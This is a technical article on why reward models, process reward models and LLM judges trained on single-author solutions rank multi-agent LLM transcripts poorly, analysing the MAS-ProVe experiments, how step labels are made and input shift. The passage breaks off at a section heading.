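# Why reward models trained on single-agent reasoning transfer poorly to multi-agent LLM conversations

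## Reward models, process reward models and multi-agent conversations

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a text a numerical score for its quality. Developers of large language models (LLMs) use these scores during training, to shift an LLM's weights towards outputs that score well, and after training, to pick the best of several drafts. Almost all reward models were trained on answers each written by one language model in response to one prompt.

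In a multi-agent system, several language models, or one model under several sets of instructions, exchange messages until one of them delivers a result. Reward models built for single answers often rank these conversations badly, especially unfinished ones. The text differs from what the reward models were trained on, and what counts as a good step changes when other agents have to build on it. It is also hard to divide credit for the final result among the agents. Few experiments separate these causes, so the evidence for the failure is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it.

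### What each scorer takes in and puts out

A word problem from *MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a process reward model for multi-agent transcripts, shows how the scorers differ. Someone sells 48 tickets for a total of 2,230 dollars. Standard tickets cost 35 dollars and VIP tickets cost 60. The task is to find how much more the VIP tickets earned than the standard ones. If all 48 tickets had been standard, they would have earned 1,680 dollars. The other 550 dollars must come from the extra 25 dollars on each VIP ticket, so there were 22 VIP tickets and 26 standard ones. The VIP tickets earned 1,320 dollars and the standard ones 910, a difference of 410 dollars.

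A reward model in the plain sense takes in the prompt and one complete answer and puts out one number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into the score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the preferred one. Training then reduces a quantity called the Bradley-Terry loss. For one pair, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it as

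loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: the gap between the two scores stands for the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one, and training makes that probability as high as it can across all the pairs. Equal scores mean a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Only the gap counts. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own, and no training pair ever compares answers to different prompts.

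An outcome reward model learns from individual answers, each labelled 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not, rather than from comparisons between answers. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats as canonical, the model predicts the probability of correctness at every token, and training pushes all of those predictions towards the same final label. A solution to the ticket problem that makes two mistakes and reaches the correct answer, 410, by luck is therefore labelled correct at every token. Researchers use the name loosely, and the outcome reward model that Yazdani and colleagues trained scores only finished transcripts rather than every token.

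A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after each step of a solution, based on the prompt and the solution so far. A step is the text between two separators, which are often blank lines. On the ticket problem, a PRM might give one score after the line that sets up the equation, another after "22 VIP tickets" and a third after the subtraction. A program that needs one score for the whole solution has to combine these. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, multiplied the step scores, so one very low score makes the overall score low. Yazdani and colleagues averaged them, which lets good steps make up for a bad one.

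An LLM judge is a language model that receives a text and written instructions for grading it, and answers in words, such as which of two answers is better or whether step 3 is correct. Some process reward models (PRMs) work in a similar way. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes "generative" PRMs that write a critique of the step and then answer yes or no. The step's score is often the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

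### Two meanings of a step label

To train a PRM, somebody has to label the steps, and the literature uses the one name for scorers that learned two different quantities.

One label marks the step as correct or incorrect, given the problem and the preceding steps. Lightman and colleagues recruited human annotators to label steps, and their dataset, PRM800K, is still a common reference point. An LLM judge can do the same work more cheaply. Annotators often record only where the first mistake occurs. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that after a mistake, it becomes ambiguous what a "correct" step would be.

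The other label estimates the step's value, meaning the expected final reward from that point on. Nobody inspects the step at all. A program cuts the solution off after it, has a language model (the completer) finish the solution several times, and compares the endings with the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) sets out the two usual ways to turn the endings into a label:

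- soft label = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / (number of continuations)
- hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

Suppose a solution to the ticket problem has reached "22 VIP tickets", and 6 of 8 continuations end in 410. The soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. A hard label is often 1 even for a step from which the completer rarely succeeds. If it succeeds one time in ten, 8 independent tries have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of including at least one success, which is enough for a hard label of 1.

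A step's value depends on both the step and the completer. A strong completer can still succeed after a wrong step, and a weak one can fail after a correct step. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a PRM trained on such labels therefore estimates the completer's chance of success rather than the step's correctness. In a multi-agent system, the agents that have yet to act serve as the completer.

The labelling method measurably affects how well a PRM performs. Zhang and colleagues took about 860,000 solutions to mathematics problems, labelled their steps once by continuations and once with an LLM judge, and trained a PRM on each version. They trained a third on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. They tested all three on ProcessBench, which measures whether a scorer can find the first wrong step. The figures are the average F1, which balances accuracy on solutions with and without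 errors, and the accuracy when the PRM picks one of eight complete answers.

| Source of the step labels | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking one of eight answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| LLM judge | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Continuations and the judge label the same solutions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the label. The human labels cover other solutions, so that row reflects differences in both labels and data. The order reverses in the last column, but the scores there span only one point, and all three PRMs score below a plain majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). A scorer that is clearly worse at finding mistakes can therefore still choose answers at least as well.

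*Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses "reward model" for a model that judges a single step and "value model" for one that predicts long-term success, but notes that others use the terms interchangeably. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains one scorer on labels for both together. In other papers, "PRM" may refer to either, so readers have to check the training data to know what a score of 0.8 means.

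### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-N: generate N complete answers, score each and keep the highest.

Beam search uses the scorer earlier. The program repeatedly samples several possible next steps for each partial solution, scores all the results, and keeps only the top few. In one setting tested by Yazdani and colleagues, with a team of four agents, the program samples 5 next messages for each conversation and keeps the best 3 conversations at each turn. This takes 50 calls to the language model per problem, compared with 4 for a single run of the team.

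Monte Carlo tree search keeps a tree of partial solutions. In each round it moves down the tree, favouring branches with a high average score but giving a bonus to those with few visits. At the bottom it adds new branches, estimates how good they are, and uses the estimates to update the average score of every step on the path. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search are both forms of verifier-guided search, in which scores guide the choice among partial solutions. They depend on ranking unfinished text far more than best-of-N does. Yazdani and colleagues left their outcome reward model out of beam search because they would have had to complete every candidate before the model could rank any.

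Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the language model. The model writes answers, the scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An outcome score is a single number for a long solution, while a PRM scores each step, which gives the algorithm some indication of where the solution went well. Zheng and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd as an early example, in which Wang and colleagues trained a step scorer on automatic labels and used its scores as rewards. Scorer mistakes have wider effects in training than in search, because a bad reward alters the model that writes all later answers, while a bad ranking affects only one answer.

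### How a multi-agent system works

Here, an agent is a language model acting under its own role prompt, an instruction that defines its job. Agents can share the same weights. In the main experiments of Yazdani and colleagues, every agent is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, and only the role prompts differ. The Planner must write a concise plan, and the Verifier must do a second check and give only the final answer.

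The record of a run is the transcript, an ordered list of entries that each give a speaker, a message and a recipient. A partial transcript is one that has not yet reached the final answer. A schedule fixes the turn order and a set of links fixes who can send messages to whom, so an agent normally has only a local view, made up of the messages it sent or received. A scorer outside the team can take in the whole record. Four of the teams that Yazdani and colleagues built show how much these settings can vary:

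| Team | Turn order | Which messages go where |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Reader, Planner, Solver, Verifier | Each agent's message goes to the next one in line |
| Critique and revision | Solver, Evaluator, Reflector, Reviser | Evaluator and Reflector get the solution; the Reviser gets a one-line tip, without the solution |
| Consensus | Reader, Solver A, Solver B, Judge | The solvers do not get each other's work; the Judge gets all three messages |
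| Debate | Angel, Devil, Judge | Both debaters write to the Judge and not to each other |

In a pipeline, each agent builds on the one before, so an early misreading can pass to every later agent. The configuration of the pipeline above lists no link from the question to the Solver, which would leave the Solver with only the plan, although the formal definition gives every agent the question. In a debate, several agents address the same question and a judge decides, so the judge can reject a bad argument before any other agent has built on it. In the debate in the table, Angel and Devil never reply to each other. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) draws the typical debate as a two-way exchange.

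In all four teams, the same agents speak in the same order on every problem. In an adaptive system, who acts next depends on the conversation so far. Yazdani and colleagues also tried a modest version of this, in which three solvers send drafts to a judge. If at least two of them agree with the judge's own answer, the run ends. If not, three refiners revise the drafts and a final judge decides. A run takes either 4 or 8 calls, and the reported average is 5.8, so the second round ran on a little under half of the problems.

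Commercial systems can be much larger. According to Zhang, the company Moonshot reports that it used reinforcement learning to train the lead agent of its Kimi K2.5 system to create sub-agents as needed, with up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps in a run. Nobody outside the company has reproduced those figures. In such a system, the number of speakers in the transcript depends on how many sub-agents the lead agent creates during the run.

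### Two transcripts of the ticket problem

Yazdani and colleagues present two transcripts in which four agents work on the ticket problem. One ends with the correct subtraction, 1,320 − 910 = 410. In the other, the agents multiply 25 by 22 and answer 550.

That multiplication and its inputs are correct. A VIP ticket costs 25 dollars more than a standard one, and there are 22 VIP tickets, so the product is the extra income from selling those tickets at the VIP price rather than the standard price. A correct solution can even use the 550 dollars, as the surplus over 1,680 dollars that determines the number of VIP tickets. But the question asks for the difference between two totals instead, and a scorer that checks each step for sound arithmetic is unlikely to mark the second transcript down.

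## What happens when existing reward models guide multi-agent systems

The ticket problem shows how a scorer could prefer the wrong transcript, but not whether such preferences make a team less accurate. In *MAS-ProVe*, Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first systematic experiment on this question. They let existing scorers steer six multi-agent systems and counted the correct answers. On average, a PRM built for mathematics left the systems slightly less accurate than no scorer at all, even on mathematics problems. A general-purpose reward model helped a little, and an LLM judge helped more. The results are noisy, and the scorers differ in too many ways to show how much of the failure comes from having several agents.

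### One choice among three

At each decision point, the program generates three candidates for the next part of the transcript. A scorer ranks them, and the program keeps only the highest-ranked one. The decision point can be every message (the "agent level") or every full round of the system's work (the "iteration level"). The search never goes back, so it can't recover a good candidate that the scorer didn't rank first.

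Picking one of the three candidates at random would give the same expected accuracy as generating only one, so a useless scorer would leave accuracy unchanged. A drop too large to be chance means the scorer tends to rate worse candidates higher. Guidance also triples the number of calls to the agents' model, so matching the unguided system's accuracy is not a success.

Every agent is GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The six systems organise these agents differently:

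| System | How it reaches an answer |
|---|---|
| Debate | Two agents answer over three rounds and revise after reading each other's work; the program picks one of the last answers at random |
| AFlow | A search fixes one workflow in advance, and every question goes through it |
| ADAS | A designer agent writes the code for a team in advance, and that team handles every question |
| MaAS | The system selects a set of agents to suit each question |
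| DyLAN | Four agents work for up to four rounds, and the links between them can change with the question |
| MAS-Zero | The system designs a new team for each question while working on it |

The mathematics problems come from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME24 and AIME25), with 30 questions each. The third benchmark is 103 information-extraction questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants. Of these, 93 need a tool such as web search, which the agents had. AFlow, ADAS and MaAS need practice questions for their design phase, which leaves 24 of each year's 30 AIME questions for the test.

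The reward model is Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters. The PRM is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues built for mathematics. The judge is GPT-5-mini again, prompted to explain its assessment and then rank the three candidates. In the main experiment, the scorers receive the full history of the run as well as the new candidates.

### Accuracy with and without a scorer

These are the agent-level results for three of the systems, as the percentage of correct answers averaged over three runs:

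| System and benchmark | Unguided | Judge | Reward model | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, AIME24 | 74.1 | 81.1 | 71.7 | 68.1 |
| Debate, AIME25 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 54.5 | 57.1 |
| Debate, GAIA | 31.1 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| MaAS, AIME24 | 76.4 | 80.6 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| MaAS, AIME25 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 52.1 | 59.7 |
| MaAS, GAIA | 21.0 | 26.9 | 25.4 | 24.7 |
| MAS-Zero, AIME24 | 37.8 | 47.8 | 38.9 | 33.3 |
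| MAS-Zero, AIME25 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 28.9 | 20.0 |
| MAS-Zero, GAIA | 10.5 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 10.1 |

The PRM cost MAS-Zero almost 16 percentage points on AIME25, yet it improved MaAS on all three benchmarks. With six systems, two levels and three benchmarks, the full table has 36 results per scorer. The following figures are counts and calculations from that table, not numbers that Venkataramani and colleagues published:

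| | Judge | Reward model | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results below the unguided system, out of 36 | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Of these, in mathematics, out of 24 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Average change in points | +4.1 | +1.4 | −1.5 |
| Gains larger than run-to-run noise | 8 | 4 | 0 |

One further PRM result, for MAS-Zero on AIME24 at the iteration level, ties with the unguided system. Of the three scorers, the judge has the highest accuracy in 24 of the 36 settings and the general reward model in the other 12. Even in mathematics, its specialty, the PRM trails the general reward model in 18 of 24 settings.

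The last row of the table gives the results of a t-test on the published means and standard deviations, with a 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce about one false gain and one false loss per scorer. None of the PRM's gains passes the test, but several of its losses do, as do four of the reward model's losses and two of the judge's. The PRM's pattern is hard to explain as run-to-run noise, although the comparisons are not independent, because each unguided figure is the baseline for six guided ones. Only two of the PRM's significant losses are in mathematics, both on AIME25 (MAS-Zero at the agent level and Debate at the iteration level). The gains in MaAS, between 1.4 and 6.9 points, are all too small to pass the test.

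This kind of t-test also doesn't account for which questions were chosen. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points when a system is tested on 30 questions and 4.2 points when it is tested on 24, so using another year's exam could shift any single result by several points. Debate and MAS-Zero account for all of the PRM's average loss in mathematics. In the other four systems, the PRM gained 0.9 points on average, less than a third of the value of one question.

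### Finished runs and repeated rounds

Venkataramani and colleagues attribute the uneven results partly to the difficulty of evaluating unfinished transcripts. The iteration-level results in their table provide a check on this explanation. At that level, the AFlow code runs the entire workflow three times, through to the final answer, and the scorer picks one of the finished runs. This is best-of-3 selection, the kind of choice developers train reward models to make.

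Both reward models still did worse than the unguided system on both exams. On AIME24, AFlow reached 65.7% unguided, 52.7% with the reward model and 61.1% with the PRM. On AIME25, it reached 59.7% unguided, 54.2% with the reward model and 50.0% with the PRM. The judge was slightly above the unguided baseline on both. None of these differences is significant under the t-test, but the reward models' lower scores in all four comparisons give little support to the idea that they would work well if the transcripts were complete.

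The text that the scorer ranks here is unusual for a mathematics solution. It contains a concise attempt, a separate step-by-step attempt, a decision between them, the output of a program that checks the result, and the final answer, each under its own heading. The two attempts can contradict each other even when nothing has gone wrong.

Across all six systems, the PRM's average loss in mathematics is also nearly the same at the agent level (1.5 points) and the iteration level (1.6 points). Venkataramani and colleagues argue that the better level depends on the system, and that Debate benefits more from the iteration level, especially with a judge. In their own mathematics results, however, Debate with the judge scored higher at the agent level (81.1% and 63.0% on the two examinations) than at the iteration level (72.7% and 53.3%).

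An appendix experiment weakens the case against reward models. MAS-Zero can redesign its team several times, but the main experiment allowed only one iteration to save cost. With five iterations, eight of nine guided results were above the baseline. On AIME25, the PRM had lowered MAS-Zero's score by 10 points at the iteration level in the main experiment, but now raised it by 7.5, from 40.9% to 48.3%. The only decline was 0.3 points, for the PRM on GAIA. These figures are less certain than the main ones because they appear to average fewer runs: a mean of 48.3% is possible with two runs of 30 questions but not with three. Still, the same PRM helped on AIME25 when MAS-Zero had more iterations, so the one-iteration results may exaggerate how badly a PRM fits MAS-Zero.

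### Competing explanations for the judge's lead

Venkataramani and colleagues expected the judge to outperform the reward models. They hypothesized that multi-agent transcripts are out of distribution for reward models, meaning unlike their training data, while a general language model handles unfamiliar text better. Their slides for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, present the claim about transcripts and scalar reward models as fact. The experiment does not test this hypothesis, because it compares scorers that differ in size, training, subject and method, and none of them, including the judges, was trained on multi-agent transcripts.

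The explanation is still plausible. In the published code, the class that records a run stores each message under a step number and has no field for the speaker. A scorer that uses this record has to infer from the wording alone whether a message is a plan, a solution or a criticism.

The PRM fell below the baseline in 7 of 12 GAIA settings, but the change of subject from mathematics explains little of this. A PRM trained on mathematics has no obvious way to evaluate a web search, yet it lost 1.3 points on average on GAIA, compared with 1.5 in mathematics.

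A more serious confound is that the judge is a much more capable model than the two scorers with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It is also the same model as the agents, and research on LLM judges has found that they can favour their own outputs. Venkataramani and colleagues tried two other judges at the agent level, which helps to separate these effects. GPT-4o-mini is an older and weaker OpenAI model. FARE-20B is a judge with 20 billion parameters that some of the same researchers had fine-tuned for evaluation. Averaging the published results over the six systems gives:

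| Scorer at the agent level | AIME24 | AIME25 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 55.9 | 18.8 |
| PRM | 67.5 | 51.7 | 18.6 |
| Reward model | 70.2 | 54.5 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 71.2 | 57.1 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 74.1 | 58.8 | 22.5 |
| FARE-20B as judge | 74.9 | 60.5 | 22.5 |

GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, beat the PRM in 16 of 18 settings. It is weaker than the agents and is not the model they run on, so neither superior problem-solving ability nor self-preference can explain that result. Its lead over the general reward model is much smaller: 1 point on AIME24, 2.6 points on AIME25 and zero on GAIA. The evidence that judges outperform reward models in general, and not only the PRM, therefore comes mostly from the stronger judges.

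FARE-20B scored higher than GPT-5-mini in 12 of the 18 settings, which suggests that training a model to evaluate can matter more than using the agents' own model. The entry for DyLAN on GAIA with GPT-4o-mini may contain a copying error, because its mean and standard deviation both match the unguided result.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini differ by only 1 to 3 points as judges, less than they differ as solvers. Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that checking a transcript takes less ability than producing one. But a small gap is to be expected even if one judge is considerably better, because a judge can only choose among three candidates, and its choice makes no difference when all three are right or all three are wrong.

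The judges also have an easier format because they see the candidates side by side, while each reward model scores each candidate separately. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on answers by single models and found that comparing pairs usually worked better than rating each answer alone. Many judges gave top marks to a large share of the ten answers, and the most lenient gave them to all ten. Scores from a newer model can also cluster together. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a verification method using gpt-5.6-luna scored 180 recorded agent runs from 36 tasks in which some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, yet 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Scores that close together can still be in the right order, but a small error is enough to reverse them.

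A judge can also solve the problem itself before ranking the candidates. In one published example, the agents must find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. All three candidate responses are unfinished, but the GPT-5-mini judge derives the full solution. It finds that 27,904 of the 32,768 subsets qualify, which gives a probability of 109/128 and a requested sum of numerator and denominator of 237. It then rejects the candidate whose formula gives 55,552 subsets, more than exist, and keeps one with correct intermediate counts. A PRM outputs only step scores and doesn't write a derivation, so part of the judge's lead may come from having a capable model attempt the problem again.

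The paper and its appendix also don't explain how the program combines the PRM's step scores to rank whole messages, and the choice of method can change which message wins. Multiplying the scores favours a message with three steps scored 0.9 each (a product of 0.73) over one with ten steps scored 0.95 each (0.60), while averaging favours the longer message. Some of the PRM's losses could come from the combining rule rather than from the scores themselves.

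### The same PRM on single-agent solutions

One could isolate the effect of having several agents by applying the same scorers to solutions that GPT-5-mini wrote alone on the same questions. The appendix to Venkataramani and colleagues' paper has no such control, although they already had suitable solutions from having GPT-5-mini solve every AIME question 30 times on its own to measure difficulty. Scoring groups of three of those 1,800 solutions with the two reward models and the judge would have shown whether the ranking of the scorers changes when there is only one author.

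The nearest substitute comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose study shares two authors with the multi-agent one and uses the same PRM. They ran beam search on solutions by single models, treating each line as a step. At every step, the scorer chose 5 of 10 partial solutions, and the model continued each of the 5 in two ways. They report the benefit as

h = (accuracy with the scorer − greedy accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − greedy accuracy)

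Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always picks the most likely next token, and the best possible accuracy is that of a selector that never makes a mistake. If these were 60% and 80%, an h of 0.195 would mean an accuracy of 63.9%.

The PRM's h, averaged over mathematics and programming, was 0.195, compared with 0.138 for the best of ten judges, a model with 70 billion parameters, and −0.139 for random choice. In mathematics, the PRM outperformed every judge by a wide margin. It also helped with programming, which it was not trained on, so it can sometimes be useful in an unfamiliar subject.

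The PRM outperforms the judges when one model writes the solution but does worse than they do when several agents write it. The multi-agent setting could explain the reversal, but Zhou and colleagues also used older judges, mostly easier problems and weaker models to write the solutions. They also found that small judges tended to make results worse when guiding much larger models in mathematics. A PRM with 7 billion parameters may have the same difficulty assessing GPT-5-mini, whether one agent or several wrote the solution.

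The difficulty of the AIME questions does not by itself explain the failure. *R-PRM* (2025) reports results for the same PRM on AIME24, where it chose among eight complete solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much weaker model than GPT-5-mini. A single solution was right 11.2% of the time, the PRM's choice 16.7%, and a majority vote 20%. The gap between the PRM and the majority vote is one question out of 30. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the two tied at 48.0%, against 41.0% for a single solution. The multi-agent study does not report a majority vote over three unguided runs, which would be a natural comparison because it takes the same number of agent calls as guidance.

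Zhang and colleagues found that this PRM was better than GPT-4o at locating the first wrong step in single-author solutions, but worse than o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-5-mini is a later reasoning model, so its advantage over the PRM can be explained without any special difficulty in multi-agent transcripts. GPT-4o-mini's advantage on those transcripts is harder to explain that way, because it is a smaller version of GPT-4o, which the PRM beat on single-author text. Finding the first error is a different task from choosing among three candidates, but this comparison gives more support than any other published one to the view that the transcripts themselves cause trouble for the PRM.

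Two other groups, Yazdani and colleagues and Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026, *KV-PRM*), trained scorers on transcripts of the teams they wanted to guide. Kuang and colleagues collected separate training data for each team layout, including a sequence of reader, planner, solver and verifier, and labelled each agent's message by how often the search tree below it led to correct answers. They compared a PRM that rereads the whole transcript with one that reuses the KV cache, the internal data that a language model stores while it writes. They report that the second, which needs less computation, matches the first on three sets of mathematics problems. Both were trained on multi-agent transcripts. Because the comparison includes no PRM trained on single-agent solutions, the study supports using PRMs in teams but does not measure how much the training data matters.

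### How much history the judge needs

The main experiment gave the scorers the full history, which may have disadvantaged them all. Venkataramani and colleagues tried four kinds of input with GPT-5-mini as the agent-level judge: the current message alone, the current message with a summary of what came before, one summary of everything, and the current message with the full history. For Debate, the figures for the current message alone and for the full history are identical throughout, so only the other five systems show any difference between those two inputs.

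In mathematics, the judge did better without the history in 9 of 10 settings. The average gain was about 1 point on AIME24 and 6.6 points on AIME25, where DyLAN rose from 70% to 80%. On GAIA, the judge did about equally well with and without the history. The mathematics result is surprising, because without the history the judge cannot check a message against earlier ones. Venkataramani and colleagues suspect that a long history distracts the judge. Alternatively, a message on a mathematics problem may usually restate enough of the solution to be judged without the history.

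Summaries gave mixed results. In MaAS, the judge's input averages 8,826 tokens per question with the full history and 651 with a single summary, and accuracy was higher with the summary on both AIME exams. In DyLAN, the single summary raised accuracy by 10 points on AIME25 but lowered it by 3.3 on AIME24. On GAIA, summaries gave the worst results in five of the six systems, presumably because a summary can drop the exact name or number a search found.

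According to its heading, a summarising prompt in the appendix is for the PRM, the reward model and two of the judges, but the published comparison of inputs covers only the judge. We don't know whether the PRM would also have done better with a shorter input. This would be easy to test, and a large improvement would mean that some of the failure comes from the length of the transcript rather than the number of agents writing it.

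### Steadier answers to the same questions

Finally, Venkataramani and colleagues examined which questions guidance helps with, again using only judges. They sorted the AIME questions by how often GPT-5-mini solved them alone, and compared the unguided systems with two guided versions, one using the GPT-5-mini judge and the other using whichever combination of judge and input had scored best for each system. The gains were modest at every level of difficulty. Mainly, the guided systems solved more questions in all three runs instead of one or two. Questions that a system had failed three times rarely became reliable successes.

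Venkataramani and colleagues summarise this as better stability rather than capability, but the two are closely linked in an experiment with three runs. If guidance raises the chance of solving a question from 80% to 90%, the chance of three successes in a row rises from 51% to 73%. The count of stable successes therefore exaggerates a moderate improvement in accuracy on questions the system could already solve.

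Some failed questions will seem to recover even without guidance, so the apparent rescues need similar caution. A question that a system solves one time in five has a 51% chance of failing in all three runs, and a 49% chance of at least one success in the next three. Choosing the best combination for each system after seeing the test results also makes guidance look better than it would on new questions.

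However good a scorer is, it can only select from what the agents have written. In one published GAIA transcript, the task is to name the country whose flag stands out among certain entries in a German library's search engine. One candidate response contains no answer, and the other two give Switzerland and cite datasets that supposedly confirm it. The correct answer is Guatemala, so whichever candidate the judge keeps, the system continues with a wrong answer or none.

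## How the scorer's input changes from one author to many roles

Venkataramani and colleagues suspected that multi-agent transcripts differ too much from the text that reward models learned from. An input shift is the precise form of that suspicion. Let τ be a partial transcript together with its question, s*(τ) its correct score, and p(τ) its density, meaning how often such a text turns up. An input shift occurs when

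p_use(τ) ≠ p_train(τ), while s*(τ) stays the same.

Training reduces the average error over the training texts. What matters afterwards is the average over the texts in use:

error in use = Σ p_use(τ) · ( ŝ(τ) − s*(τ) )²

where ŝ(τ) is the score that the model puts out. Mistakes on texts that are rare in training cost almost nothing there. Suppose a scorer is off by 0.5 on every text that contains a critic's remark, and one training text in 10,000 contains one. Those mistakes add 0.000025 to the training error. If half of the texts in use contain such a remark, they add 0.125, which is 5,000 times as much.

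The scoring layer returns a number for any text, and a score of 0.9 doesn't show whether the text resembles the scorer's training data. Testing the scorer on more single-author solutions won't expose its errors on multi-role conversations either.

Input shift damages a search only when the scorer's error differs between the candidates. If a scorer rated all of a Planner's messages 0.3 too low, it would still rank three candidate plans in the same order. The useful experiments therefore check whether the ranking changes.

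### Seven changes in the text

Yazdani and colleagues name four differences between multi-agent transcripts and single-agent reasoning: score granularity, schedule and graph, heterogeneity, and partial observability. Mixed authorship, disagreement and length add three more. Invented messages about the ticket problem illustrate each:

| Change | Example | Name in Yazdani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
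| A step becomes a whole message | A Planner's message: "Let v be the number of VIP tickets. Solve 60v + 35(48 − v) = 2230. Then subtract the standard revenue from the VIP revenue." | Score granularity |
| Role prompts change style and purpose | A Verifier with orders to give only the final answer: "410" | Heterogeneity |
| Turn order and routing matter | "Solving the Planner's equation gives 22", which makes sense only after the plan has arrived | Schedule and graph |
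| Each agent sees part of the record | A Reviser that received a tip but no solution: "Starting again from the question, …" | Partial observability |
| Different models write different turns | One solver uses algebra; another tries "20 gives 2180, 21 gives 2205, 22 gives 2230" | – |
| Repetition, quotation and disagreement | "You wrote '25 × 22 = 550'. The question asks for something else." | – |
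| Transcripts grow longer | "As Solver A found in round 1, v = 22", several thousand tokens after round 1 | – |

Most of the measurements come from text by a single author, and only a few of the changes have a test on multi-agent transcripts.

### Message-sized steps

A PRM usually learns from short steps separated by line breaks, but an agent's message may contain many line breaks or none. Message length also varies. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the four agents in Yazdani et al. write about 700 tokens per run, or roughly 175 per message. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, three agents write about 100 tokens in total.

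The claim that this change hurts PRMs on multi-agent transcripts is only an inference. Venkataramani and colleagues compared scoring by message with scoring by round, but switching between the two also changed the candidates the scorer chose between.

### More steps and longer transcripts

PRMs are likely to do worse on long solutions because each step adds another chance of error. Suppose a PRM accepts a correct step 98% of the time, and the program rejects a solution as soon as one step fails. If the errors are independent, a correct solution with 5 steps passes about 90% of the time, but one with 30 steps passes only about 55% of the time.

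*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. For a solution with T steps, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the PRM's score is at least (σ² − 2γ)T, where σ² is the variance of the error at a single step and γ corrects for correlation between steps. The paper's bound for outcome reward models does not grow with T.

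The contrast is less decisive because the theorem for outcome models assumes much of what one would want to prove, namely that the variance of their error stays below a constant at any length. For PRMs, the error grows because errors add up over the steps, as they do when a program multiplies the step scores. The experiments instead used the lowest step score, whose error need not grow in the same way.

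In those experiments, Lee and colleagues compared outcome reward models and process reward models (PRMs), each in a generative form, which writes out a check before scoring, and a discriminative form, which outputs only a number. On mathematics problems with steps labeled by humans, the discriminative PRM generally beat the discriminative outcome model, as earlier work had found. On multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law and health, with steps labeled by a language model, the two discriminative models did about equally well. The generative outcome model did best overall, and the generative PRM was not competitive.

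When Lee and colleagues sorted the solutions by number of steps, both PRMs did worse relative to the outcome models as the solutions grew longer. The evidence from comparing subjects is weaker. The correlation between the average length of a subject's solutions and the scorer's gain over a majority vote is −0.608 for the generative PRM but only −0.058, practically zero, for the discriminative one.

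The generative PRM also had a measurable input shift. The researchers trained it on written checks of solutions and kept a check only if its verdicts on the steps agreed with the labels. Checks of long solutions seldom passed this filter, so too few of the remaining 94,156 training examples were long. The generative outcome model had 171,780 examples. The Wasserstein distance (how far one distribution has to move to match another) between solution lengths in training and in the test was 3.08 for the generative PRM and 0.53 for the outcome model. The generative PRM gained less in subjects where its distance was larger (a correlation of −0.625).

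Label quality could also explain the reversal outside mathematics. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted human step labels, the discriminative PRM performed much worse. One model wrote each solution, so the study provides only indirect evidence about long multi-agent transcripts.

LLM judges can have trouble with long inputs. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had four judges choose between two answers based on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Most did well on texts shorter than 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 all four fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The judges often broke the required answer format or wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict, so bad judgement wasn't the only cause. One large model scored 0% on long reasoning tasks at 128,000 tokens, a score that random guessing would be unlikely to produce.

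Additional training on long texts helped, but not enough to make the judges reliable. It raised Qwen3-8B from 31.3% to 43.9% on Tang and colleagues' full benchmark, where random choice would give 37.5%.

*MemoryRewardBench* (2026) reports a milder decline. Most of its scorers stay above 50% up to 64,000 tokens, although many become inconsistent beyond 32,000 when the two candidates swap places. The MaAS histories in the experiment by Venkataramani and colleagues averaged 8,826 tokens, which is long enough to impair scoring according to *LongRM* but not according to *MemoryRewardBench*. Venkataramani and colleagues tested shorter inputs on multi-agent transcripts, but only with a judge.

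### Mistakes that a later message corrects

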